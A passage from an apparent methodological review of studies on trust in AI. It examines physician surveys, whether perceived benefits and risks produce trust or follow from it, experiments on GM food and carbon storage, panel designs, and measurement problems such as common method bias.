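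However, the questions used a scale from 1 to 5, so average scores can't fall outside that range. The paper reports scores from 0.70 to 6.21 for perceived risk and from 0.76 to 5.88 for intention. Either the researchers transformed the scores without explaining how, or the data contain an error. The interaction is possible, but the evidence for it is too weak to rely on until someone repeats the study.

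### Is ease of use more important to physicians than usefulness?

*How physicians embrace AI* (Cicin and Gürkan, 2026) surveyed 414 physicians in Türkiye online between June and September 2023. The study modeled trust as depending on five beliefs, and the intention to use AI as depending on trust and those same beliefs. The trust questions were mainly about competence, so they mostly measured perceived trustworthiness.

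| Belief | Effect on trust | Direct effect on intention | Total effect on intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to use | .28 | .06 (not significant) | .10 |
| Colleagues and others expect them to use it | .24 | −.05 (not significant) | −.01 |
| AI is useful | .17 | .28 | .31 |
| They are able to use it | .11 | −.03 (not significant) | −.02 |
| Using AI is a good idea (attitude) | .04 (not significant) | .54 | .54 |

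In a survey of physicians, Cicin and Gürkan found that ease of use had the largest effect on trust, which they attribute to the good first impression that an easy system makes. But 71% of the physicians worked in institutions that did not use AI, so many were probably imagining how easy it would be to use. The survey also didn't define AI, so some physicians may have been thinking of chatbots and others of software that reads scans.

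It is also uncertain whether ease of use predicts trust more strongly than colleagues' expectations or usefulness, because the 95% confidence intervals for ease of use (.17 to .38), colleagues' expectations (.14 to .35) and usefulness (.06 to .28) all overlap. Ease of use correlates with trust at .47 and usefulness at .45, but usefulness also correlates at .69 with attitude, which is in the same equation. If ease of use and usefulness were the only predictors, their weights would be .35 and .31. In a second analysis, the researchers combined ease of use and usefulness into a single variable, which had no significant effect on trust.

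Usefulness clearly matters more than ease of use for Turkish physicians' intention to use AI. Trust has an effect of only .14 on that intention, compared with .45 among the practitioners in the Emirates and .38 among the student teachers. This doesn't necessarily mean that trust matters less to the physicians, because the analysis also includes their attitude to using AI, which correlates with intention at .79 and leaves less for trust to explain.

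Cicin and Gürkan suggest that health professionals may be more sensitive to risk than other users because patients' lives are at stake, but their survey can't test this because their model has no measure of perceived risk. The survey also can't separate competence from trust. The clearest evidence on how competence affects professionals' trust is still the survey of software developers at GitHub and Microsoft, in which the quality of an AI tool's output had by far the largest weight.

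### Do professionals follow their colleagues?

Professionals often learn about a new tool from colleagues. A doctor who has never used an AI tool that reads scans may trust it because a respected radiologist does. This could be sensible, since the radiologist has seen how the system performs, or it could spread one person's mistaken impression through the department.

The Turkish study is the only one of the three to test whether peer influence affects trust, and its coefficient of .24 supports such an effect. The total effect of peer influence on intention to use AI is about zero, but this may understate the role of colleagues. Physicians whose colleagues expected them to use AI were more willing to do so (a correlation of .35) and more likely to find it useful (.46). Colleagues may persuade each other that AI is useful, but the model does not include a path from peer influence to perceived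 usefulness. It is also possible that physicians who like AI simply assume their colleagues approve of it.

The practitioner study from the Emirates measured acceptance with a scale that included a question about social influence, so it can't show whether colleagues affect acceptance.

An experiment could tell some physicians that most of their colleagues rely on a system and others that few do, while giving both groups the same figures for its accuracy. If the groups still differed in how much they trusted the system, that would be much stronger evidence that colleagues influence trust.

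### Answering for errors and checking the output

Professionals may have to answer for an error even when AI contributed to it. If a doctor accepts an AI system's reading of a scan and misses a tumour, the patient is harmed, and the doctor may face a complaint or a lawsuit. This should make perceived risk matter more to the doctor. But liability can also encourage reliance on AI, because a doctor who ignores a tumour the system marked could look negligent if the warning is on record.

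None of these three studies measured liability or varied who was responsible for an error. Researchers could test its effect fairly easily by describing the same AI system to two random groups of doctors, telling one that the hospital is liable for the system's errors and the other that the doctors are. If liability matters, the second group should be less willing to rely on the system, or at least check it more often, even if both groups think it is equally accurate.

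We should expect trust to predict use less strongly among professionals when they can check an AI system's output quickly. A radiologist who checks the system's reading of every scan hardly needs to trust it. When checking takes as long as doing the work from scratch, professionals have to either trust the system or gain little from it.

Professionals may also be less able to check AI than they think. Of the practitioners in the Emirates, 49% agreed that they were well informed about AI, yet 41% thought that its output is free of bias and only 17% correctly answered that it isn't. Clinical skill helps a doctor notice that a system has missed a tumour in one scan, but it may not reveal that the system misses more tumours in women than in men, because that pattern appears only across many patients. The practitioners weren't asked to check any real output, so the study didn't test whether being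 able to do so changes their trust.

### Are professionals afraid that AI will replace them?

A patient can welcome an AI system that reads scans as well as a radiologist, while the radiologist may see the same accuracy as a threat. Greater competence could increase perceived risk for someone who fears losing their job. The radiologist might trust the system to read scans correctly and still oppose its use. If a survey measured only acceptance, researchers could mistake this opposition for distrust.

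Larger surveys have asked health professionals about this fear of being replaced. A survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 54 countries, described in a review by Alsalloum and colleagues, found that those who knew less about AI were more afraid. Younger radiographers were especially concerned about their jobs in a survey of 1,020 radiographers in Africa, but older and more experienced nurses felt more threatened in a survey of 553 nurses in the Emirates. The effect of age may differ by profession, perhaps because younger radiographers have more of their careers ahead of them, while older nurses may find it harder to learn a new system.

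These surveys show that some respondents fear for their jobs, and which ones, but not how much that fear affects trust. The model for the Emirates includes AI's expected impact on the profession in its "perception" scale, which has one of the largest coefficients for acceptance (.46). However, the scale also includes how prepared practitioners feel, so a low score could mean that someone fears for their job or just wants more training. Testing the effect on trust would require separate questions about whether AI can do the task, whether it threatens the respondent's job, and whether they would be willing to rely on it.

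## Do perceived benefits and risks produce trust, or does trust shape them?

Trust and perceptions of benefit and risk probably influence each other, and a general liking or dislike of a technology seems to affect all three. Most of the coefficients for trust in AI come from surveys that question people only once, which can't show how much each influence contributes. Experiments are better suited to the question, but several of the most informative ones concern nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and carbon storage, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

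The direction of influence matters in practice. A hospital that wants patients to accept its AI scan reader could publish evidence that the system finds tumours earlier. This should work if expected benefits produce trust. If trust shapes beliefs about benefits, patients who distrust the hospital will discount the evidence, and the hospital should work on its reputation first. If trust and expected benefits both come from a general attitude to AI, neither approach will achieve much unless it changes how patients feel about AI.

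### Benefits and risks first

People need some positive expectations before they can trust, and many of these come from experience. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot has a reason to trust it, whatever they think of technology companies. Experiments on accuracy are consistent with trust following experience, since operators trusted a controller less after a fault.

The argument is weaker for benefits and harms that people can't observe. A patient with a clear scan rarely learns whether a radiologist would have read it differently, and nobody can check on their own whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. People depend on what others tell them about such questions.

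### Trust first

Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, give the example of someone going for a walk in April who doesn't know whether it will rain and consults a weather forecaster. The walker's perceived risk of rain then depends on trust in the forecaster, that is, on whether the forecaster seems able to predict the weather and willing to give an honest forecast.

Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested a causal model of why people accept gene technology. In the model, people who trust the institutions that use gene technology expect more benefit from it and see less risk. These two beliefs determine whether they accept it, and trust affects acceptance only through them. Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) called this the causal chain account.

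Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, added a step before trust, proposing that people trust institutions whose values seem similar to their own. They found that the extended model explained Zürich students' views of pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener very well. If this is right, people can trust an organisation without knowing anything about its technology, as long as they think its managers care about the same things they do.

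They also found that the relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened once they controlled for trust. We would expect this if trust affects both beliefs. In the American survey on AI in radiology, benefit and risk correlate at −.46, but the correlation weakens to about −.05 among people with equal trust, as calculated from the survey's published correlations. The relationship would also weaken if trust affected neither belief and were just a good measure of how much people like the technology.

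### One attitude behind all the answers

Risk and benefit tend to go together in the real world, because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless, but people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this perception to feelings. People who liked an activity judged its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

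Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people use their overall feeling about something as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. They called this the affect heuristic, after psychologists' word for good or bad feeling. A competing explanation was that people work out whether the benefits exceed the risks and give that net judgement in answer to both questions, which would produce the same negative correlation between perceived risks and benefits without any shortcut.

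The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by giving people less time to think. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and mobile phones. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they wanted. The correlation between risk and benefit, averaged across the 23 items, was −.37 with the time limit and −.12 without it. Time pressure should make it harder to weigh pros and cons carefully, so the stronger correlation suggests that the students used a shortcut. The evidence is less clear when the correlation is calculated separately for each student. The averages were then −.45 with the time limit and −.33 without it, and the difference was only borderline significant.

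Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, extended the idea to trust. They used three sets of British data on GM food to compare the causal chain account with the associationist account, in which trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit all express a more general judgement. Affect accounted for much of the shared variation in these beliefs and the acceptability of GM food. They concluded that trust in the regulators was an indicator of how acceptable people found GM food rather than a cause of it. On this view, when people say whether they trust the regulators, their answers partly reflect whether they like GM food. Eiser, Miles and Frewer also favoured the associationist account.

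All these studies measured trust in companies, scientists or regulators, not in the technology itself, which affects how well each account applies to AI. A person can distrust the government for decades before hearing of gene technology, and that distrust could easily shape their first impression of the technology. But a person can hardly trust a particular AI system before believing anything about it. The causal chain account is therefore more plausible for trust in an AI company than for trust in its chatbot, and most of the AI surveys measure trust in the chatbot.

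### Why good fit can't settle the order

Suppose a survey finds that trust in AI correlates at .50 with perceived benefit and at .60 with acceptance. If benefit leads to trust and trust leads to acceptance, benefit and acceptance should correlate at

.50 × .60 = .30

With both arrows reversed, people accept AI for some other reason, perhaps because their employer uses it, then come to trust it, and then notice its benefits. This model implies a correlation between perceived benefit and acceptance of .60 × .50, which is also .30. So does a model in which trust causes both. If the correlation in the data is .30, all three models fit perfectly, and a larger sample would not help us choose between them. Statisticians call such models equivalent.

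Surveys can still rule out some causal models. If trust affected acceptance only through perceived benefit, trust and acceptance should correlate at .50 × .30 = .15, far below the .60 in the data. The data can therefore show that trust belongs between perceived benefit and acceptance, but not the direction of causation.

A model in which one general attitude shapes trust, perceived benefit and perceived risk, and in which benefits and risks have no effect on trust, can fit the data just as well. In the American radiology survey, trust correlates at .81 with perceived benefit and −.54 with perceived risk. Suppose that a general attitude to AI in radiology correlates at .98 with trust, .83 with perceived benefit and −.55 with perceived risk, and that nothing else connects the three. Multiplying these figures in pairs reproduces all three published correlations, including the one between benefit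 and risk. This isn't strong support for the associationist account, because one attitude can usually reproduce three correlations.

Researchers who study AI have drawn the arrows both ways.

| Survey | Direction in the model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Benefit and risk affect trust | .23 and −.08 |
| Alipanahzadeh and colleagues | Benefit and risk affect trust | .64 and −.25 |
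| Gu and Zhang | Risk affects trust | −.24 |
| Alsalloum and colleagues | Trust affects benefit and risk | .19 and −.30 |

*The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust* (2023), a survey of 607 ChatGPT users, also treats trust as the outcome. One predictor is users' answer to a single question comparing ChatGPT's benefits with its risks.

Esmaeilzadeh (2020), in *Use of AI-based tools for healthcare purposes*, chose the opposite order, with mistrust affecting perceived risk. In April 2020, American online workers read about a device that analyses a patient's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis and treatment without a doctor. The analysis covers 427 of them, although the abstract gives 307. In the model, seven concerns, including mistrust, affect perceived risk, and perceived risk and benefit affect the intention to use such devices, a form of acceptance. Mistrust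 here means the belief that AI's diagnoses and recommendations don't deserve trust. Its coefficient on perceived risk is .20, compared with .36 for the worry that AI will reduce contact with doctors and .22 for the worry that it will malfunction.

The correlations in the same paper don't match this description. Mistrust correlates negatively with perceived risk (−.48) and positively with perceived benefit (.50) and intention to use (.45). A high score in that table probably means trust, not mistrust. If so, trust is about as closely related to perceived benefit as to perceived risk, but the model has an arrow only to risk. Readers who saw only the diagram would conclude that mistrust makes people see medical AI as riskier but has nothing to do with how useful they think it is.

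Some researchers estimate influence in both directions at once. Kelley (2014) did this for attitudes to genetic modification, using five national surveys in Australia with 8,730 respondents, and found that the feedback effects were large and that ignoring them was seriously misleading. Such models are usually difficult to estimate because they need a variable that affects one belief without directly affecting the other. For example, researchers might use an accounting scandal at a company to separate the effect of trust on perceived benefit from the reverse effect. The scandal should damage trust in the company without making its software less useful. If it also made people doubt the software's test results, the estimates would be wrong, and researchers might not be able to tell from the survey data.

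Siegrist (2021) acknowledged in a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, that most of the studies were surveys and provided limited information about causality. Siegrist, whose gene technology model treated trust as a cause of perceived benefits and risks, called for more experiments on whether trust influences people's attitudes to a technology or results from them.

### Telling people about benefits and risks

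An experiment can change one belief and leave the others alone, and the three accounts then predict different results.

| What people read | If benefits and risks produce trust | If trust shapes benefits and risks | If all express one attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is more useful than they thought | Trust rises | Trust stays the same | Trust rises and perceived risk falls, provided people like the technology more |
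| The organisation behind it is honest | Perceived benefit and risk stay the same | Perceived benefit rises and perceived risk falls | Both change only if people like the technology more |

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave 213 American students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Depending on their group, students read only that the risks were high or low, or only that the benefits were high or low. The text on nuclear power's low risk described its safety record and the inspectors at each plant, and did not mention benefits. Students who read it lowered their rating of the risk from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10, and also raised their rating of the benefits from 5.3 to 6.0.

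Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts changed the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and stayed the same in most of the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

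| What people read | Average change in the other rating (10-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls by 1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises by 0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls by 0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk falls by 0.14 |

The last row counts against the idea of a single attitude. People who read that the benefits were low rated the benefits lower, but they did not see more risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may arouse stronger feelings, or that people know useless technologies are rarely dangerous. Bad news about AI's usefulness might therefore make people less enthusiastic without making them more afraid.

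The replication makes it fairly certain that information about risk can change perceived benefit. But Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their replication nor the original study directly tested whether feelings produce the effect. People may instead infer one from the other, for instance by assuming that a government would allow a risky technology only if it was useful, or that a safe one must be well made. They may also take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good.

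These experiments did not measure trust, but they matter for models of trust because regression coefficients describe what happens when one belief changes and the other doesn't, and information about a technology often changes both. Suppose the weights calculated earlier for AI in radiology, .71 for benefit and −.21 for risk, are causal. A campaign that raised perceived benefit by one standard deviation and thereby lowered perceived risk by 0.46 would then raise trust by .71 + .21 × .46, or about .81, rather than the .71 implied by the benefit weight alone.

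Researchers have begun to use similar designs for AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on large language models as a source of health information, which randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. In four of them, people read a series of cards about the risks, and in some of these they first read about the mechanisms that produce the risks. The researchers then measured how much people trusted the models for health information, and how this compared with their trust in an ordinary web search for five types of health task. The design tests whether information about risk affects trust, which a survey can't do. Knowing whether the cards also made the models seem less useful would help distinguish a direct effect of perceived risk from a change in general attitude.

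The source of the information can complicate such an experiment. If Maria's medical app warned her that it sometimes misses ulcers, she might see more risk in using it and trust it less, but trust the company more for admitting the problem.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) varies both benefits and risks. Participants read about the use of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. One version describes only the advantages. Three others add a paragraph about a risk, such as officials becoming too dependent on AI or people being unable to challenge its decisions fully. In another, humans do the work. The outcomes include trust in government, which is different from trust in AI, as well as people's sense of control and support for AI. The researchers expected the benefits-only version to raise trust in government compared with the human version, but that comparison changes two things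 at once, because the text both introduces AI and praises it. Comparing the benefits-only version with one that adds a risk is a clearer test, because only the extra paragraph differs.

### Do attitudes come before trust in the messenger?

An experiment on GM food gives the associationist account its best support. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) first measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. The consumers then read either information about a specific product or balanced, general information about genetic modification in food. The researchers attributed the information to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Afterwards, they measured perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust in the source.

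Information about GM food had little effect on people's attitudes to it, and the perceived qualities of the source contributed very little to any change. If trust came first, people should have been more influenced by a source they trusted. Instead, their attitudes to GM food seemed to determine how far they trusted the source. Someone who disliked GM food and read an industry leaflet about it apparently came to doubt the industry's motives rather than change their mind.

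Two limitations make this result less decisive. The researchers could vary the leaflets but not people's existing attitudes, so something else, such as a general suspicion of large companies, might have caused both those attitudes and the distrust. The leaflets also persuaded hardly anyone, so the experiment was a weak test of whether trust makes information more persuasive.

Europeans had also been arguing about GM food for years by then. Perhaps trust influences people's attitudes as they form, and established attitudes then influence trust. This is compatible with the finding by Pauer and colleagues that trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk about equally strongly however much people felt they knew, because a correlation can stay the same when the direction of influence changes. Many people already have firm opinions about chatbots, but few are likely to have one about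 the AI that reads scans at their local hospital. If this idea is right, the hospital's reputation should matter more for the scan reader than a chatbot company's does for its chatbot.

### Changing how much people trust an organisation

In *Origins and consequences of public trust*, Terwel (2009) tested the causal chain account by changing trust itself. The experiments concerned carbon capture and storage, a technology that puts carbon dioxide underground to limit climate change. Few people knew much about it. In one experiment, 73 Dutch students read about an anonymous "Organization A". Some read that it had a lot of knowledge and experience of carbon dioxide and often gave accurate information. Others read that its knowledge was limited and its information not always accurate. The students also learned whether the organisation was for or against the technology. They then all read about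 two benefits and two risks it had mentioned.

As intended, students trusted the organisation described as competent more (5.2 out of 7) than the one described as less competent (3.5). The table shows their average views of the technology.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Competent, in favour | Competent, against | Less competent, in favour | Less competent, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | 5.56 | 4.15 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
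| Perceived risk | 4.22 | 5.12 | 4.59 | 4.52 |
| Acceptance | 4.71 | 3.28 | 4.25 | 4.60 |

Students adopted the organisation's view when the organisation seemed competent, but otherwise its view made no clear difference. Because Terwel assigned the descriptions at random, this is good evidence that trust in an organisation can change perceived benefits and risks, at least among students reading about an unfamiliar technology.

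The experiment also shows that more trust doesn't always mean more acceptance. Average acceptance was about 4.0 with the competent organisation and 4.4 with the less competent one, because students also listened to the competent organisation when it opposed the technology. Siegrist's model predicts that trust raises acceptance, but it concerns trust in institutions that use gene technology and presumably approve of it. People who trust a university that warns about medical chatbots might likewise become less willing to use one.

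Terwel then did a similar experiment on integrity with 75 other students, describing the organisation as honest and open or as dishonest and often misleading. Students tended to reject what the dishonest organisation wanted. Their acceptance of the technology averaged 3.6 when that organisation was in favour and 4.7 when it was against. With the honest organisation, acceptance averaged 4.8 when it was in favour and 4.1 when it was against, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

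This time, the causal chain did not fit the data. Distrust changed acceptance but had only a weak and uncertain effect on perceived benefit, and the effect of the organisation's position on perceived risk did not depend on its honesty. When Terwel reversed the chain, so that acceptance affected perceived benefit, the model fitted better. Terwel's explanation is that students reacted emotionally to the dishonest organisation, rejected what it wanted, and then justified this by judging the benefits to be smaller. Trust based on competence might therefore follow the causal chain account, while distrust based on dishonesty might fit the associationist account better.

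If Maria learned that the company behind her medical app had misled customers, she might decide against the app immediately and only then start to doubt that it saves time. A survey would record low trust and low perceived benefit, and a researcher might conclude that the app needed better features. But Terwel proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not measure the students' emotions.

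Even the experiment on competence doesn't establish the whole causal chain. Terwel randomised what students read about the organisation, but not how much benefit they saw in the technology. The students reported perceived benefit and acceptance in the same questionnaire, so some may have decided whether they accepted the technology before judging its benefits. Perceived benefit predicted acceptance strongly (.64) and perceived risk did not (−.09), but it is still an assumption that perceived benefit comes before acceptance. Testing this would take an experiment that changed perceived benefit directly.

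### Following the same people over time

Another approach is a panel study, which asks the same people the same questions more than once. With two rounds, researchers can estimate

- Trust₂ = *a* · Trust₁ + *b* · Benefit₁ + error
- Benefit₂ = *c* · Benefit₁ + *d* · Trust₁ + error

where the small numbers are the rounds. If expecting benefits leads people to trust AI later, *b* should be positive. If trust leads them to expect more benefits later, *d* should be. Both can be positive if the influence is mutual.

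Surveying people twice is better than surveying them once, because later answers can't cause earlier ones, but a stable attitude can still mislead researchers. Suppose everyone's attitude to AI doesn't change and each of the four answers correlates with it at .80. Any two answers then correlate at .64 (.80 × .80), and the regression gives *b* and *d* a value of .64 / (1 + .64) = .39 each. The researchers would report strong influence in both directions when there was none. This happens because each answer measures the attitude with some error, so a person's earlier answer about benefits contains information about their attitude that their earlier answer about trust doesn't.

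With three or more rounds, researchers can compare each person's answers with that person's own average to test whether someone who expected more benefit than usual in one round also trusted AI more than usual in the next. They would find no such link in the invented example, because each person's answers vary only by chance.

Pauer and colleagues cite a study by Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in which trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident predicted how people later responded to the risk. Trust clearly came before those responses. But people who liked nuclear power before the accident probably trusted its managers more and worried less afterwards, so the finding is also compatible with the associationist account.

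If hardly anyone changes their mind between rounds of a repeated survey, there is little change to explain, and the survey is almost as uninformative as a single one about whether trust shapes perceived benefits and risks or the reverse. Connor and Siegrist's *The stability of risk and benefit perceptions* examined how stable people's views of gene technology were over two years.

In the three-wave study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0, then stayed about the same at 4.9. The standard deviation fell from 1.5 to 1.0, so participants' views became more alike. The paper describes trust as becoming more differentiated, because views of AI's reliability, data safety and ethics changed separately. This is some evidence that people's answers don't all reflect a single attitude toward AI. Gillespie and colleagues'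 repeated surveys add to that evidence, since trust fell between 2022 and 2024 while perceived benefits did not change in most countries. But averages like these can't show whether a person's beliefs about benefits changed before their trust did.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) followed individuals more closely. Gig drivers used an AI tool that recommended when to work on seven days over two weeks, and the researchers tracked how the drivers' trust changed when the tool presented uncertainty in different ways. Before using the tool, the drivers answered trust questions about its competence and reliability, how well they understood it, how attached they felt to it and how much faith they had in it. A similar study could test the direction of influence by also asking drivers each day how much they expected the tool to increase their earnings and how much they thought they might lose by following it.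 If drivers who expected higher earnings than usual one day trusted the tool more than usual the next, but higher trust than usual did not lead to higher expectations, that would support the models in which perceived benefits produce trust.

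## Do the surveys measure separate things, and do their answers predict behaviour?

Survey questions about trust, benefits, risks and safeguards overlap, so models built on them probably overestimate how closely these beliefs are connected. The answers predict each other better than they predict behaviour. In the 47-country survey, the four pathways explain 79% of the variance in trust, but trust explains only about 23% of the variance in how often people say they use AI.

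### What does 79% of the variance mean?

Nine of the 16 questions that Gillespie and colleagues used to measure trust are about whether AI is trustworthy, such as whether it is accurate and safe, rather than whether the respondent is willing to depend on it. Believing that AI is accurate and safe is close to believing that it is competent and that its risks are low. The predictors include concern about inaccurate results and hacking, and the belief that current law helps make AI safe. Consistent answers will therefore produce a correlation between the predictors and trust, whether or not these beliefs affect people's willingness to depend on AI.

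An invented example gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose willingness and perceived trustworthiness correlate at .70. Confidence in the law correlates at .50 with willingness and at .70 with perceived trustworthiness. If a researcher adds the two standardised trust scores together, confidence in the law correlates with the total at

(.50 + .70) / √(2 + 2 × .70) = .65

Confidence in the law explains 42% of the variance in the combined "trust" variable, compared with 25% of the variance in willingness alone. Because Gillespie and colleagues modelled the combined variable, the four pathways might explain much less than 79% of the variance in people's willingness to trust AI.

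People distinguish between the beliefs inside the combined variable. On average, 65% agree that AI is technically able, and 52% agree that it is safe and ethical. In Egypt, 83% agree that AI is accurate and helpful and 72% that it is safe, compared with about half and about a third in Finland. But a gap in averages doesn't show that the two scales measure separate things, because the ratings would correlate perfectly if everyone rated safety one point below accuracy.

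### Testing whether two scales are separate

Two scales have discriminant validity if they measure different things. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) examined the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote it in 2000 for automated systems. It has seven positive statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five negative ones. In the original study, trust and distrust correlated at about −.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one scale.

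Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each participant saw one system behave well and the other badly. The car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or got some wrong, for instance by saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video.

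Average trust was about 4.3 out of 7 for the systems that behaved well and 2.0 for those that behaved badly. Average distrust was 2.6 for the first group and 4.9 for the second. The questionnaire scores therefore reflect how an AI system behaves, which is reassuring because researchers usually can't check this with opinion surveys.

The researchers then compared a model with one latent variable to a model with separate variables for trust and distrust. The two-variable model fitted better, with a CFI of .952 instead of .887 and an RMSEA of .103 instead of .157. They recommend reporting two scores and never averaging all 12 statements. But an RMSEA of .103 is still well above the usual limit of .06, so even the two-variable model doesn't describe the answers very well.

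Two other common tests use the correlation between latent variables:

- **The Fornell–Larcker test** compares how much variance a latent variable explains in its own statements, on average, with how much it shares with the other latent variable. The first figure should be larger.
- **The heterotrait–monotrait ratio** compares correlations between statements from different scales with correlations between statements from the same scale. It is roughly the correlation between the scales after correction for measurement error, and researchers usually want it below .85 or .90.

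Trust and distrust correlate at −.70 in this study, or about −.77 after correction, so they share about 59% of their variance. Distrust explains only slightly more of the variance in its own statements (60%). The scales pass the first test narrowly and the second by a wider margin.

Trust is harder to distinguish from "situational trust", which the researchers measured with other questionnaires and regard as related but distinct. The two scores correlate at .85, and correction raises this to at least .88. By the stricter limit, the two don't count as separate, although researchers developed them for different purposes.

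Two scales can also look nearly identical when a study compares excellent systems with terrible ones, yet fairly distinct in a study of a single system. This study pooled answers from people who had watched different videos, and a dangerous car both lowers trust and raises distrust, which strengthens the correlation between them. The correlations among people who watched the same video can be estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. They are only about −.46 between trust and distrust, and about .73 between trust and situational trust.

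### The habit of agreeing

Common method bias is a correlation that arises because researchers measured two things in the same way. Some respondents agree with most statements or prefer high numbers. Others try to be consistent, or are in a good mood when they fill in the questionnaire. If a habit of choosing high numbers accounts for a share *m* of the variance in two scales, the correlation in the data is

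*r*(observed) = (1 − *m*) × *r*(true) + *m*

With *m* at .10, a true correlation of .50 becomes .55, while a true correlation of −.50 becomes −.35. The habit makes positive relationships look stronger and negative ones look weaker. This affects the comparison of benefits and risks, because a high score is favourable to AI on the trust and benefit scales but unfavourable on the risk scale.

If respondents tend to choose high numbers, the American survey on AI in radiology could overstate the weight of benefit relative to risk. Its published correlations give weights of .71 for benefit and −.21 for risk in a regression with both. If a tenth of the variance in each scale came from this habit, the weights without it would be about .57 and −.36. Benefit would still count for more, but its weight would be about one and a half times that of risk, rather than more than three times. Nobody knows whether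 the habit was this strong among those respondents, but a bias of 10% would be easy to miss.

Researchers have several checks for common method bias, each with a weakness:

- **Harman's single-factor test** puts every question into one factor analysis. Researchers usually conclude that the bias is not serious if the first factor explains less than half the variance. A habit that accounts for 10% would pass easily, even though it can change the weights as much as in the radiology example.
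- **A marker variable** is a scale that should have nothing to do with the topic, such as a taste for travel. If it correlates with trust in AI anyway, the correlation gives an estimate of the bias. But a question about travel won't detect people's wish to appear consistent about AI.
- **A common latent factor** is an extra variable in the structural equation model that affects every answer. Researchers can't tell whether it represents a habit of answering or a real general attitude to AI. If the associationist account is right, removing this factor removes the attitude they were trying to study.

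It is better to prevent the problem by mixing positive and negative statements within each scale, asking about benefits and trust in different weeks, or measuring the outcome from records of what people did. Gillespie and colleagues removed respondents who answered too quickly or failed attention checks, including some who kept choosing the same answer. This removes careless respondents but not careful ones who lean slightly towards agreement.

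### Is distrust more than a lack of trust?

If trust and distrust are separate, one person can have a lot of both. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to find scientific literature. A person who has never used a chatbot might have little of either. A single score would barely distinguish this person from someone who has had bad experiences with chatbots, although the first may need information and the second may need a better chatbot. The 35% of people in the 47-country survey who are unwilling to trust AI include both types.

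The chatbot example is less convincing than it looks because it involves two tasks. Mayer and colleagues would ask what the person trusts the chatbot to do. Asking about one task at a time may remove much of the apparent mixture of trust and distrust.

Feelings provide another kind of evidence. Scharowski and colleagues asked participants about the emotions they felt while watching the videos.

| | Correlation with trust | Correlation with distrust |
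|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | .41 | −.17 |
| Negative feelings | −.32 | .46 |

If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two numbers in each row should be the same size with opposite signs. The researchers take the difference as support for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. An earlier version of *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) also cites brain-imaging research that links trust more with areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

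However, a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern in the table. By the formula above, a habit that accounted for 7% to 12% of the variance would be enough to turn perfectly mirrored correlations into these ones. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that mixing positive and negative wording could also explain why the statements split into two groups, but they reply that psychologists have theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Those reasons justify testing the idea further, perhaps with positively and negatively worded statements for both attitudes, but they can't rule out the effect of wording.

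*Support for Businesses’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Tam, Kim and Gong, 2025) measured trust and distrust separately in a survey of 420 Australians, representative by age and gender. The questions were about businesses that use AI, not AI itself, and they measured perceived trustworthiness because they covered respondents' beliefs about those businesses. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average of 3.23 to the statement that businesses are "responsible and reliable" in their use of AI, and 3.25 to the statement that the way businesses use AI is "irresponsible and unreliable".

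Both averages are above the midpoint, although the statements contradict each other. Some people may have thought of a good bank for one statement and a bad online shop for the other. Others may have agreed with both because agreeing is easy. Either way, a survey with only the first statement would have found that Australians slightly trust businesses with AI, and one with only the second would have found slight distrust.

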